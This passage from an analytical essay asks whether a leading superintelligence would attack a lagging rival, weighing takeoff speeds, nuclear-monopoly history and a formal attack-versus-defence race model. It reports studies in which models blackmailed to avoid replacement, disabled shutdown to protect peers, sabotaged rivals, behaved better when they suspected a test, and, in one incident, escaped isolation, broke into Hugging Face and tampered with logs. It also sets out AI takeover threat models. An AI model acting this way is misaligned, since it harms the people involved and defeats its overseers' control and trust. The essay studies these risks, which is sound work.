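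A benevolent judgement can also be mistaken. Laggard's makers will presumably believe their own system is the safe one and Leader is the danger. If they learn that Leader's developer is planning a pivotal act, they will have a reason to hurry or to strike first.

### Successors and copies

Laggard comes from another company, but Leader may have as much to fear from an improved version of itself. Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reason not to. The usual case for fearing AI applies here too, because an AI that builds a more capable system, like the people who built the first one, can't be sure that the new system will share its goals.

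He illustrates this with a system whose developers rewarded it for making paper clips. It got its rewards by bending metal into clips, and came to value doing that. It then trains a better system using the same reward. The new system discovers that casting clips in moulds is more efficient, and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips than its predecessor, but by its predecessor's standards it is wasting metal. The first system could easily copy the reward into its successor, but not its own goal, because that goal is spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read.

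Salib thinks that whether a system would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger, improving AI, and making sure that an improved version keeps its goals. He thinks they will most probably come in that order, since most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody can yet guarantee a system's goals. If they do, an AI of roughly human ability would see the risk and stop improving itself until it had found a way to pass on its goals.

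*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an article on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost anything. Some improvements look safe enough for both views to be partly right. Leader could run the same program on more chips, or replace a slow calculation with a faster one that provably gives the same answers. Salib accepts that better hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, though he suspects that a large gain in speed alone could change what a system prioritizes.

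Salib predicted that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human ability, at least if the AIs could decide. So far the models have helped to build their successors. METR estimates that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which would be hard to explain if the models were holding back much. But these models do the research because people ask them to, so their help is little evidence of what a system would do if it had long-term goals of its own and could refuse.

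If Salib is right about Leader, its fear of successors gives it another reason to stop Laggard. Suppose Leader can complete its takeoff only by building improved versions of itself, and it spends six extra months making sure they keep its goals. It would then be able to act on a world scale at month 18 instead of month 12, and it would lose its lead unless Laggard had paused for the same reason. If Leader stopped Laggard first, it could take as long as it liked.

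Leader could also face a rival from its own developer, which could train a replacement within a month or two. Salib gives two reasons why AIs might hinder people's work on better AI. A new system could be as dangerous to existing AIs as to people, and people tend to stop running an old model once they have a better one. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of behaviours for developers to test for, includes a model sabotaging its successor's release or trying to replace the successor with a copy of itself. The entry shows that researchers take this possibility seriously, but it doesn't show that such behaviour is common.

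Copies are a simpler case, but they aren't always harmless. An exact copy of Leader is an ally if Leader wants as many theorems as possible to be proved, but if Leader wants to prove as many as possible itself, the copy is a competitor with the same abilities and an equally strong claim on the chips. Salib expects such self-regarding goals to be common, because training rewards a system for what it does and not for what others do. That is less obvious for today's models, since a developer may run thousands of copies at once and train them all as a single model, which gives no copy a reason to put itself ahead of the rest.

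Copies can also develop different goals, since further training may change one copy's goals and not another's. Salib notes that large organisations often do things that none of their members intended. A copy becomes a rival if it is strong enough to interfere with the original and its goals either come to differ from the original's or were self-regarding from the start. A stolen and retrained copy of Leader would be an especially awkward rival, because it would know a lot about how Leader thinks.

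### How present models treat their replacements and one another

Researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence, but they have observed what current models do when another model is about to replace them. The best-known study, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), placed 16 models from several developers in a simulated company, where they could read staff email and send messages without approval. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a model could discover that an agent with different goals was about to replace it, or that the company was changing its strategy. In one scenario, it also found a secret about the executive who was going to shut it down.

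Many of the models used the secret for blackmail. VentureBeat reports that leading models did so between 65% and 96% of the time when they faced both a shutdown and a conflict of goals. The rate was 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Some models did it even after writing in their reasoning that it was unethical. Explicit instructions not to do such things lowered the rate from 96% to 37% in one comparison.

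Either kind of pressure alone was enough. All 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when their goals conflicted with the company's new direction, even without a threat of replacement. In another variation, there was no goal conflict, and the replacement was a better model with the same goals. Models still resorted to blackmail, and some gave distrust of the new model's true intentions as a reason. This is the worry Salib describes, but it is also what a character in a science fiction story might say.

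The second explanation has some support. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Anthropic's older models behaved this way because their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, which hadn't prepared them to act on their own inside a company. According to the paper, the models fell back on what they had learned from reading and treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name from its own.

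Kutasov and colleagues then tried several remedies on the older models. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, its average rate of misbehaviour in three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its values. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well and carried over better to other situations. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. According to *Teaching Claude why*, the company's shorter account of the work, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in the test.

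A perfect score on this test is weaker evidence than it looks. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on close imitations of the test improved the score without reducing misbehaviour in a broader audit. Newer models may also have read about the test, so the team used models that had completed their main training before Anthropic published it. Models also often suspect they are being tested. In the original study, Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the cases where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it thought it was being evaluated. A newer model may therefore score well because it behaves better or because it is better at recognising tests.

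In all these scenarios the model risked being replaced, and the victim of the blackmail was a person. The scenarios show how models respond to that risk, but not how they would treat another AI running alongside them. Other studies come closer to that question and find no general hostility. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that all eight models it tested acted to keep another model from being shut down, although nobody had asked them to. They gave misleading answers, disabled shutdown mechanisms and tried to copy the other model's weights to safety. They did this even for models that had been uncooperative towards them, and more often for cooperative ones, at rates of up to 99%.

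The researchers aren't sure why. They suggest that the models may be imitating the way people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*). The result counts against the idea that an AI will see any other AI as an enemy. But the other model wasn't competing for anything the tested model needed, so it wasn't a rival in the sense used here. The tested models also tried harder to preserve themselves when another model was present.

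AI models have sabotaged one another when competing. In *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), fifty AI agents reviewed one another's papers over ten rounds of a simulated contest for publication. Ten of them belonged to two rings of five allies. Under two different sets of rules, ring members running on a DeepSeek model sabotaged outsiders' papers at 75% and 80% of their opportunities, compared with sabotage rates of 12% and 20% for agents outside the rings. All these agents ran on the same model, so having allies explains the gap better than the model itself does.

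Agents can also cooperate when they run on different models. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied pairs of agents in which one had learned to approve the other's work on too little evidence. When the researchers replaced one partner with an agent running on a different model, the habit returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. This suggests that a current model doesn't treat another as a rival merely because a different company made it; what the two stand to gain or lose from each other matters more.

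Training matters too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models in 400 simulated cases, a quarter of which involved undermining other agents to gain an advantage over them. A case counted as a failure if the model achieved the harmful aim and a monitoring system missed it. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro, though the two were similarly capable, so ability alone doesn't seem to determine how a model treats its competitors.

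These findings are hard to extend to a superintelligence. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a systematic review that found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking in current systems, and suggests that they are probably not yet sophisticated enough for it. That may be so, but the same explanation could be given if the theory were wrong, so the lack of examples is weak evidence either way. If much of the models' behaviour in these tests comes from stories and human habits, we cannot tell from the blackmail or the loyalty what a system would do after working out for itself what served its goals. The results do show that developers have not always got the behaviour they wanted, and that better training can change it a great deal.

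The tests also leave out cases where a system has a chance at near-absolute power, which is where Tarsney thinks the argument is most useful for prediction. No experimenter can offer a current model a believable chance of that kind, and a model clever enough to use one would have good reason to suspect a test.

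## Would the lead be large enough to stop the others?

From month 12 to month 18, only Leader can act on a world scale. How much it can do in that time depends on how much more capable it is than Laggard, and a lead of a few months can mean a huge or a slight difference in capability.

### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

Suppose both systems start at capability C and double it every *d* days, but Laggard starts L days later. After *t* days Leader's capability is C × 2^(*t*/*d*) and Laggard's is C × 2^((*t* − L)/*d*). Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 2^(L/*d*). The starting level and the date cancel out, so the ratio depends only on how many doublings fit into the lag.

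With a lag of 120 days, Leader would be 4 times as capable as Laggard if capability doubled every 60 days, but only 1.26 times as capable if it doubled once a year. The last column uses the running example's six-month lag, counted as 180 days.

| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a 120-day lag | Ratio with a 180-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 1.26 | 1.41 |
| 180 days | 1.59 | 2 |
| 60 days | 4 | 8 |
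| 30 days | 16 | 64 |

Progress might also speed up. Suppose the lag is 120 days and the doubling time falls from a year to 60 days. If each system speeds up its own development, Laggard goes through the same acceleration 120 days after Leader, so the lag stays the same and the ratio rises from 1.26 to 4. But if the speed-up comes from better chips and published discoveries that reach both systems on the same day, the ratio stays at 1.26 and the lag shrinks to 20 days, the time Laggard now needs to grow by 26%.

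### Why four times as capable doesn't mean four times as powerful

Capability has no natural unit. Being four times as capable might mean running four times as many copies of an equally good researcher. Those copies wouldn't make four times as many discoveries if they duplicated one another's work, and their discoveries would still have to be turned into factories or armies. A small lead can also matter more than the ratio suggests. If both systems are looking for the same flaw in a computer network, the one that finds it a day earlier may take control of the whole network.

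In a discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and even a ten-thousandfold rise would give it only a modest share of world output. The leading AI companies now spend far more than a billion dollars, so they would need a smaller increase in productivity to reach the same scale, but still a large one.

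Another participant replied that a project needn't own half the world economy if it can defeat a few important armies or steal wealth faster than others produce it. Christiano answered that stealing works only for a project that is better at it than the rest of the world. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a rich AI company's assets than to let it rob everyone else.

Leader's task is smaller than world conquest, since it only has to stop Laggard and any later rivals. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how such an advantage might come about, defines it in terms closer to that task, as the ability and a plausible political will to keep everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. A bloc of countries that enforced an AI treaty with harsh penalties could meet this definition without a war. The condition about will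 makes sense for a democracy that could release a plague but never would. For Leader, it is better to ask about ability first, because people dispute whether an AI would use such an advantage.

### Bostrom's argument from takeoff speed

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between competing projects. His examples are six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop. The second country was about 49 months behind the first on the atomic bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on intercontinental missiles and 60 on missiles with several separately aimed warheads.

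If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate. If it lasts somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

Bostrom's example of an in-between case has the same timing as Leader and Laggard, with a one-year takeoff and a six-month lead. He supposes that a system needs nine months to reach the "crossover", the point at which it does most of the work of improving itself, and that progress is explosive from then on. Leader would reach the crossover at month 9 and finish its takeoff at month 12, while Laggard would not reach the crossover until month 15. At month 12, Laggard would be six months into its takeoff but would have made much less than half the progress, and Bostrom thinks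 Leader could use the gap to disable it.

He also expects copying to become harder as the gap widens. A project that has fallen far behind may no longer understand the leader's discoveries or have the equipment to use them. And an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe.

### The case for a shared takeoff

The economist Robin Hanson rejected this picture in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that an AI that could rewrite its own program might go from modest ability to overwhelming power very quickly, inside a single project. Hanson replied that farming and industry had each made the world economy grow far faster without leaving one small group in charge, because knowledge leaked and people traded. He also doubted that a few deep insights would account for most of an AI's ability. If intelligence consists of many tools and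 a large stock of knowledge, no project can build it all alone.

One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better tools. The team's inventions changed computing, but its lead did not keep growing. Since the debate, several companies have advanced almost together, as Hanson would expect, but largely with one general method, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

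Christiano expects a takeoff that is gradual but still very fast by historical standards. According to *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, he defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Larsen finds this definition arbitrary and would rather estimate the time between particular milestones. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems within another year.

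A gradual takeoff would give others time to prepare. Christiano wrote in the reading group that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but that he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. By the time Leader could act on a world scale, governments and companies would have years of experience with slightly weaker systems and would be using them for defence.

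He made an exception for sudden changes in what counts as valuable. If AI research went quickly from a small part of the economy to the most important part, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He thought this fairly unlikely, since investors and governments would probably see the change coming.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even a gradual takeoff could leave one project in control. He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's slogan that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

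He claims that a thirty-year lead would have been enough during the industrial era. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have beaten the entire world of 1910 about nine times out of ten, which is a gap of about 400 points in the rating system of competitive chess. If progress becomes 10 times as fast, a three-year lead should be worth as much as thirty years was then. If it becomes 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months should be. He thinks leads of this size are reasonably common in technology.

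To maintain such a lead, a project must keep its secrets and give up the money it could earn by selling them. Kokotajlo expects spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, because people will still do most of the leaking. He also notes that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had gone years without a profit while its parent company covered the losses. By his figures, though, Leader's six-month lead would match a thirty-year lead only if progress were at least sixty times as fast as in the industrial era.

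Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a serious mistake in his argument by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, although the distance between them grows. But if a strong wind behind both cars provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. He concludes that if the leading project makes only a small part of the world's discoveries itself, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

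Kokotajlo didn't give up the conclusion entirely. He thinks that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company. He also quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. They differ more over companies. Kokotajlo pictures a company, probably already under the control of its own AI, gaining power over the government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting the US army.

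Whether the lead grows depends largely on where the acceleration comes from. If AI systems inside each company do most of the work and the company publishes little, then little of the acceleration is shared, and the leader's advantage in capability can grow. The AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic, and the company's secrecy about it, suggest that this is starting to happen, but competitors have so far caught up within months.

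### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

A takeoff lasting only days now looks very unlikely. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a March 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, points out that the supply of chips is limited and that training a new model takes about three months. Even with very aggressive assumptions, the model of takeoff speed it cites predicts that takeoff would last months.

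The report distinguishes three kinds of explosion by how much of the work AI takes over. The probabilities are the report's own very rough guesses at how likely progress would be to accelerate.

| What AI automates | Slowest step | Chance of acceleration | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software research | Training new models (months) | About 50% | Possibly one company |
| Software research and chip design | Printing new chips (many months) | About 75% | The US and the allies that supply its chip industry |
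| All of this and chip production | Building factories (years) | About 90% | Many countries and companies |

The kind of explosion most likely to leave one project in charge is therefore also the least likely. Forethought considers a case in which rapid software progress stalls after roughly a thousandfold improvement and the next advance has to wait for new chips. A stall would help whoever is behind. If Leader stopped improving at month 10, Laggard would reach the same level at month 16.

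Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, look at newer evidence on software, much of it about a quantity called *r*. This is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI does all the research and the effective number of AI researchers grows in step with efficiency, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress then speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, while at exactly 1 every doubling takes equally long.

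Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At 1.2, each doubling would take 11% less time than the last, and at 1.9 it would take 28% less. They calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. At that speed, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

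These figures come from limited data, and nobody has yet automated all AI research. Researchers also have to run experiments on chips to test ideas. Chan and colleagues point out that if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, improvements in software alone can't keep accelerating, which would rule out such an explosion. The available evidence doesn't settle whether experiments must grow this way.

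A country might also gain a decisive advantage by getting rich. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines how the leading country in AI could do this without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Countries that grow at the same constant rate keep their shares of the world economy, but if growth keeps accelerating, a country that is slightly ahead pulls further away. Forethought thinks that country could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, but only if it tried hard.

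The main obstacle to such a lead is that technology spreads to other countries. A reply on LessWrong to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that it spreads at a human pace, so if China were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, its ideas wouldn't reach the United States 100 times as fast.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled two competing economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. In some of his thousands of simulations, which varied the assumptions, imitation and slow investment let the follower catch up. In others, even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without any intelligence explosion, because wider use of AI produced data and profits that were used to build still more AI. The follower had a much better chance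 of preventing this while the gap was small. Sytsma assumes that people keep control of their systems, so the model covers what Leader's country could achieve, not what Leader could do on its own.

### Factories, energy, experiments and people

The leader would do its thinking on computers but would have to carry out many of its plans in the physical world, and six months is a short time for a plan that begins with building a chip factory. A new weapon may need factories and a great deal of energy. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists further difficulties that critics have raised, such as physical experiments, fitting the weapon into existing armed forces, and the risk that it fails in its first real use. Chan and colleagues warn that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and special materials need supply chains.

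At first, Leader would also depend on the people who run power stations, drive lorries and repair machines. If they died or refused to work for it before it had robots to do their jobs, Leader might lose the computers it runs on.

But Leader might get people to work for it. The reading group discussed how Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. One participant objected that disease had helped them, and another that many local rebels had joined them. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI would have such help too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge afterward. An AI with human allies would need far fewer factories of its own, though it would have to keep those allies loyal.

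These bottlenecks matter least for attacks on computers, because Leader could do most of the work with the chips it already had. Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as an area where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. So Leader's lead could be large enough to ruin Laggard's training but far too small to defeat an army.

### The American nuclear monopoly

For 49 months, from its first atomic bomb test in July 1945 to the Soviet Union's in August 1949, the United States was the only country with a weapon that seemed decisive. Americans knew during that time that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, so anyone who wanted to use the monopoly had to do so soon.

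After the United States developed nuclear weapons, Bertrand Russell, a philosopher who had long campaigned against war, and John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, both wanted it to attack the Soviet Union or threaten to. Some senior American officers also argued for a "preventive war". Bostrom describes how the United States might have built up its arsenal, threatened any country that began a nuclear programme, and bombed that country's industry if the threat failed.

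The United States government proposed a peaceful alternative, the Baruch Plan, in 1946. The country would have given up its nuclear monopoly, and an international agency would have controlled uranium, thorium and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have lost their veto in nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and rejected the plan.

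The United States did not start a preventive war partly because it might not have won. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs yet, but the United States had only about nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. Bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet fighters and anti-aircraft guns. In Grace's reading group, one participant pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He guessed that Stalin would have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. American officers had similar doubts. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

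The likely deaths were another reason to oppose such a war. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the debate into the mid-1950s, when the United States had many more bombs and the Soviet Union still had few ways to strike back. Dwight Eisenhower, president from 1953, objected that "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The idea never went beyond a strategy exercise.

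Bostrom says only that the United States "may have had" a decisive advantage or been in a position to achieve one, so the case is hard to use as evidence about restraint. If the United States held back because it expected to lose, or to win only a ruined Europe, we can't infer from its example what a government would do with a truly decisive advantage. The case does suggest that a four-year monopoly on a revolutionary weapon may not be decisive without the means to produce and deliver it in quantity.

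### Would an AI show the same restraint?

Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be less restrained than human governments by several things, including aversion to risk. He observes that people rarely bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state would not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. An AI whose goal gives every extra unit of resources the same value has no such aversion. But both bets leave the expected amount unchanged, so this AI would be indifferent to them. It would prefer to take them only if the odds were slightly better.

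An AI's training determines whether it has a goal that could make a gamble for more resources worthwhile. If Leader wants to prove as many theorems as possible, twice the computers may be worth nearly twice as much to it. It would gain almost nothing from a gamble for the whole world if it wants one city's water to stay clean. A cautious Leader might also attack if it saw leaving Laggard alone as the bigger risk.

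Moral rules are another restraint that, in Bostrom's words, "need not apply" to an AI. That is true, but it doesn't show that an AI would probably lack them. Developers train their models to follow such rules, with mixed success, as the blackmail experiments showed. Nobody knows whether an AI, or a human ruler, would keep following rules learned in ordinary work if offered near-absolute power.

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be less confused than people about what would happen if it seized power. People hesitate partly because revolutions often turn out differently than their leaders promised. Better reasoning would reduce this uncertainty, but it wouldn't reveal facts that Leader has no way to check. In a podcast summary on AI and nuclear deterrence, Rodriguez stresses that nobody can test a first strike on the real target. A strike that destroyed 95% of a thousand warheads would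 still leave fifty. Leader might fear these less than a government would, since it could keep copies of itself in many places, but only if those copies could survive without the cities and power stations that the warheads would destroy.

Bostrom's case is strongest on internal division. A hundred human conspirators have to worry that sixty of them will seize power from the other forty, and that thirty-five of the sixty will then turn on the remaining twenty-five. A unified agent doesn't have this problem. But the leader would probably run as a great many copies, whose goals could drift apart.

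Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI assigned about 1,200 AI agents to computer-security tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. So large numbers of AI agents can already coordinate without anyone telling them to. But these agents had similar tasks and nothing to divide among themselves, whereas Bostrom's conspirators quarrel over who gets the power.

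The last restraint he discusses is the harm an attack would do, which has little to do with whether the attacker is an AI. He imagines a country so far ahead that it could instantly disarm all others with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged. Such a country would find a first strike much more tempting than the United States did in the 1940s, even if it had a human government that disliked risk and obeyed moral rules. A Leader that was only four or eight times as capable as Laggard might not be able to disarm it so safely, and would then have to weigh the damage an attack could do to the people, factories and power stations it still needed.

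## Would attacking a rival pay?

Whether Leader should attack Laggard depends on its chance of success and on what it would gain or lose. In their draft *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider these in turn. They start with a race between one system's attack and the other's defence, then add what the systems want and believe.

### The race between attack and defence

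The draft defines an attack as any action that permanently disempowers another system unless that system has already mounted a defence. It describes the race with four durations: the takeoff (*T*), the lag (*L*), the attack time (*A*) and the defence time (*D*). *T*, *A* and *D* are each the same for both systems.

Leader can't begin an attack until its takeoff is over, so the earliest it can finish one is *T* + *A* after its takeoff began. Laggard starts later by *L*, so its defence can't be ready before *L* + *T* + *D*. Leader therefore wins if

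*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*

The takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

*A* < *L* + *D*

In the running example, the attack time is two months, the lag is six, and both Leader and Laggard need nine months for a defence. Leader wins easily, because two months is much less than the fifteen-month total of the lag and Laggard's defence time. Leader can finish its attack at month 14, and Laggard couldn't be safe until month 27. If each takeoff lasted ten years instead of one, those dates would be months 122 and 135, still thirteen months apart.

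Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that this conflicts with Bostrom's view that a takeoff which speeds up towards the end helps the leading project. In their model, the size of Leader's advantage in capability doesn't matter, because any attack that comes before the defence works. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because takeoff time is irrelevant only if the other three times don't change with it. A system that improved very quickly would probably also attack more quickly.

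The two takeoffs might also differ in length. Laggard could have a shorter one by copying Leader's methods, and the time it saved would be subtracted from the right-hand side of the condition. In the running example, even with no takeoff at all, Laggard would be safe only at month 15, one month too late. The draft also mentions an "alignment tax", meaning that the work of making a system safe might slow it down, so a careful developer's system could lose its lead.

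### Eight assumptions

The simple model rests on eight assumptions, and each of them excludes something that could happen.

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Fixed roles | Leader defending itself, or Laggard attacking |
| Automatic behaviour | Either system deciding that an attack or a defence isn't worth the effort |
| Positional awareness | Doubt about which system is first |
| Two agents | A third system |
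| Deterministic outcomes | Luck, since an attack always works on an undefended system and never on a defended one |
| One round | Second attempts, retaliation and rebuilding |
| Private deliberation | One system responding to what the other has chosen |
| No bargaining | A deal that avoids the conflict |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later drop the first four. They discuss the others only briefly, and the last is important enough to discuss separately.

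The assumption of a single round may be the most doubtful of those remaining. If Leader wrecked Laggard's training, the other company would still have engineers who knew how to start again, and so would every other AI company. In the model, an attack counts only if its effect is permanent. Two months might be plenty of time to ruin a training run but far too little to ensure that nobody ever repeats it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which is about conflict between states, eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. If it takes years to make the effect permanent, the attack time is years, however quickly Leader can break into a computer.

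Leader also benefits from deliberating in private, because a Laggard that saw an attack coming could put everything it had into defence, or its developer could disconnect it from the internet. To avoid this, Leader would have to prepare in secret, which would probably take longer.

### Six possible orders

Nobody knows how long a superintelligence would need to attack or defend, but we can say something about the outcome without exact figures. If attacking is quicker than defending, Leader wins even if the lag is zero. If the attack time is shorter than the lag, Leader wins however quick the defence is, because Laggard is still in takeoff when the attack comes. Laggard has a chance only if the attack takes longer than both the lag and the defence.

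The three times can come in six orders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to these orders for someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack.

| Order, longest first | Does Leader win? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | Yes | 0.70 |
| Lag, defence, attack | Yes | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | Yes | 0.01 |
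| Defence, lag, attack | Yes | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defence | Only if the attack is shorter than lag and defence together | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Only if the attack is shorter than lag and defence together | 0.04 |

The four certain wins add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, since Leader might also win in the other two cases.

The figure of 0.92 illustrates the method and isn't a forecast. Nearly all of it comes from the belief that the lag is much longer than the attack. Someone who expected a lag of weeks and an attack of months would put most of the probability in the last two rows, so the lower bound would be close to zero. A lag that short is plausible. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an invented scenario based on the state of the industry at the start of 2026, two American companies are only a month behind the leading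 one.

The draft's other method assigns probability distributions to the lag, the attack time and the defence time. In one example these average 60, 6 and 3, and Leader is almost certain to win. In another they average 15, 30 and 3, and Leader's chance of winning is about 0.003. Both results are extreme partly because the draft assumes little uncertainty, with standard deviations between 1 and 3. Tripling all the standard deviations in the second example would raise Leader's chance to about 0.18.

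### Is attacking quicker than defending?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacking a rival would probably be worthwhile, and they base this on computer security. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. If each side has the resources to find one flaw in a large program, they will probably find different ones, so the attack will probably succeed. The defender is safe only when it can find and repair most or all of the flaws. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides invest little, and defenders may gain it when both invest a lot. Their draft takes this last point from work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe.

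Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance *q* of finding any given flaw, independently of the other. The attacker can use a flaw if it finds it and the defender doesn't, which happens with probability *q*(1 − *q*). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))^100. When *q* is 1%, this chance is 63%. When *q* is 50%, the attacker is practically certain to have one. At 99% the chance is back to 63%, and at 99.9% it is under 10%.

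Two mature superintelligences might well be at the top of that range, where the defender usually wins. This is a problem for arguments about superintelligence that rely on experience with human hackers. But Leader and Laggard wouldn't be equally matched during Laggard's takeoff. Leader might find 99.9% of the flaws in Laggard's computers when Laggard's human engineers and half-finished AI had found only 50%. The argument for quick offence is therefore stronger for an early attack than for a late one.

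It also applies only to computers. Leader needs only one flaw to break in, but to disable Laggard permanently it may have to destroy backups in several countries, some of them offline. Laggard needs to keep only one copy safe. The draft cites a study by Slayton that is more sceptical about whether cyber conflict favours the attacker at all.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) argues that as attacking becomes easier, the welfare of states first falls and then rises again, although political scientists have usually held that an advantage for the attacker leads to pre-emptive strikes and arms races. The paper still argues that a strong advantage for the defender is best, because states can then keep the peace with few weapons.

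### A closer contest

The running example is too one-sided to show how uncertainty affects the decision. For a closer contest, suppose that Leader expects a lag of 120 days, an attack time of 150 days and a defence time of 60 days, with standard deviations of 30, 30 and 15 days. Assume that all three are independent and normally distributed. A normal distribution allows negative times, which are impossible, but with these numbers they are too rare to matter.

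Leader's margin is the lag plus the defence time minus the attack time, and Leader wins if the margin is above zero. On average it is

120 + 60 − 150 = 30 days

Independent uncertainties combine by adding their squares, so the standard deviation of the margin is

√(30² + 30² + 15²) = √2025 = 45 days

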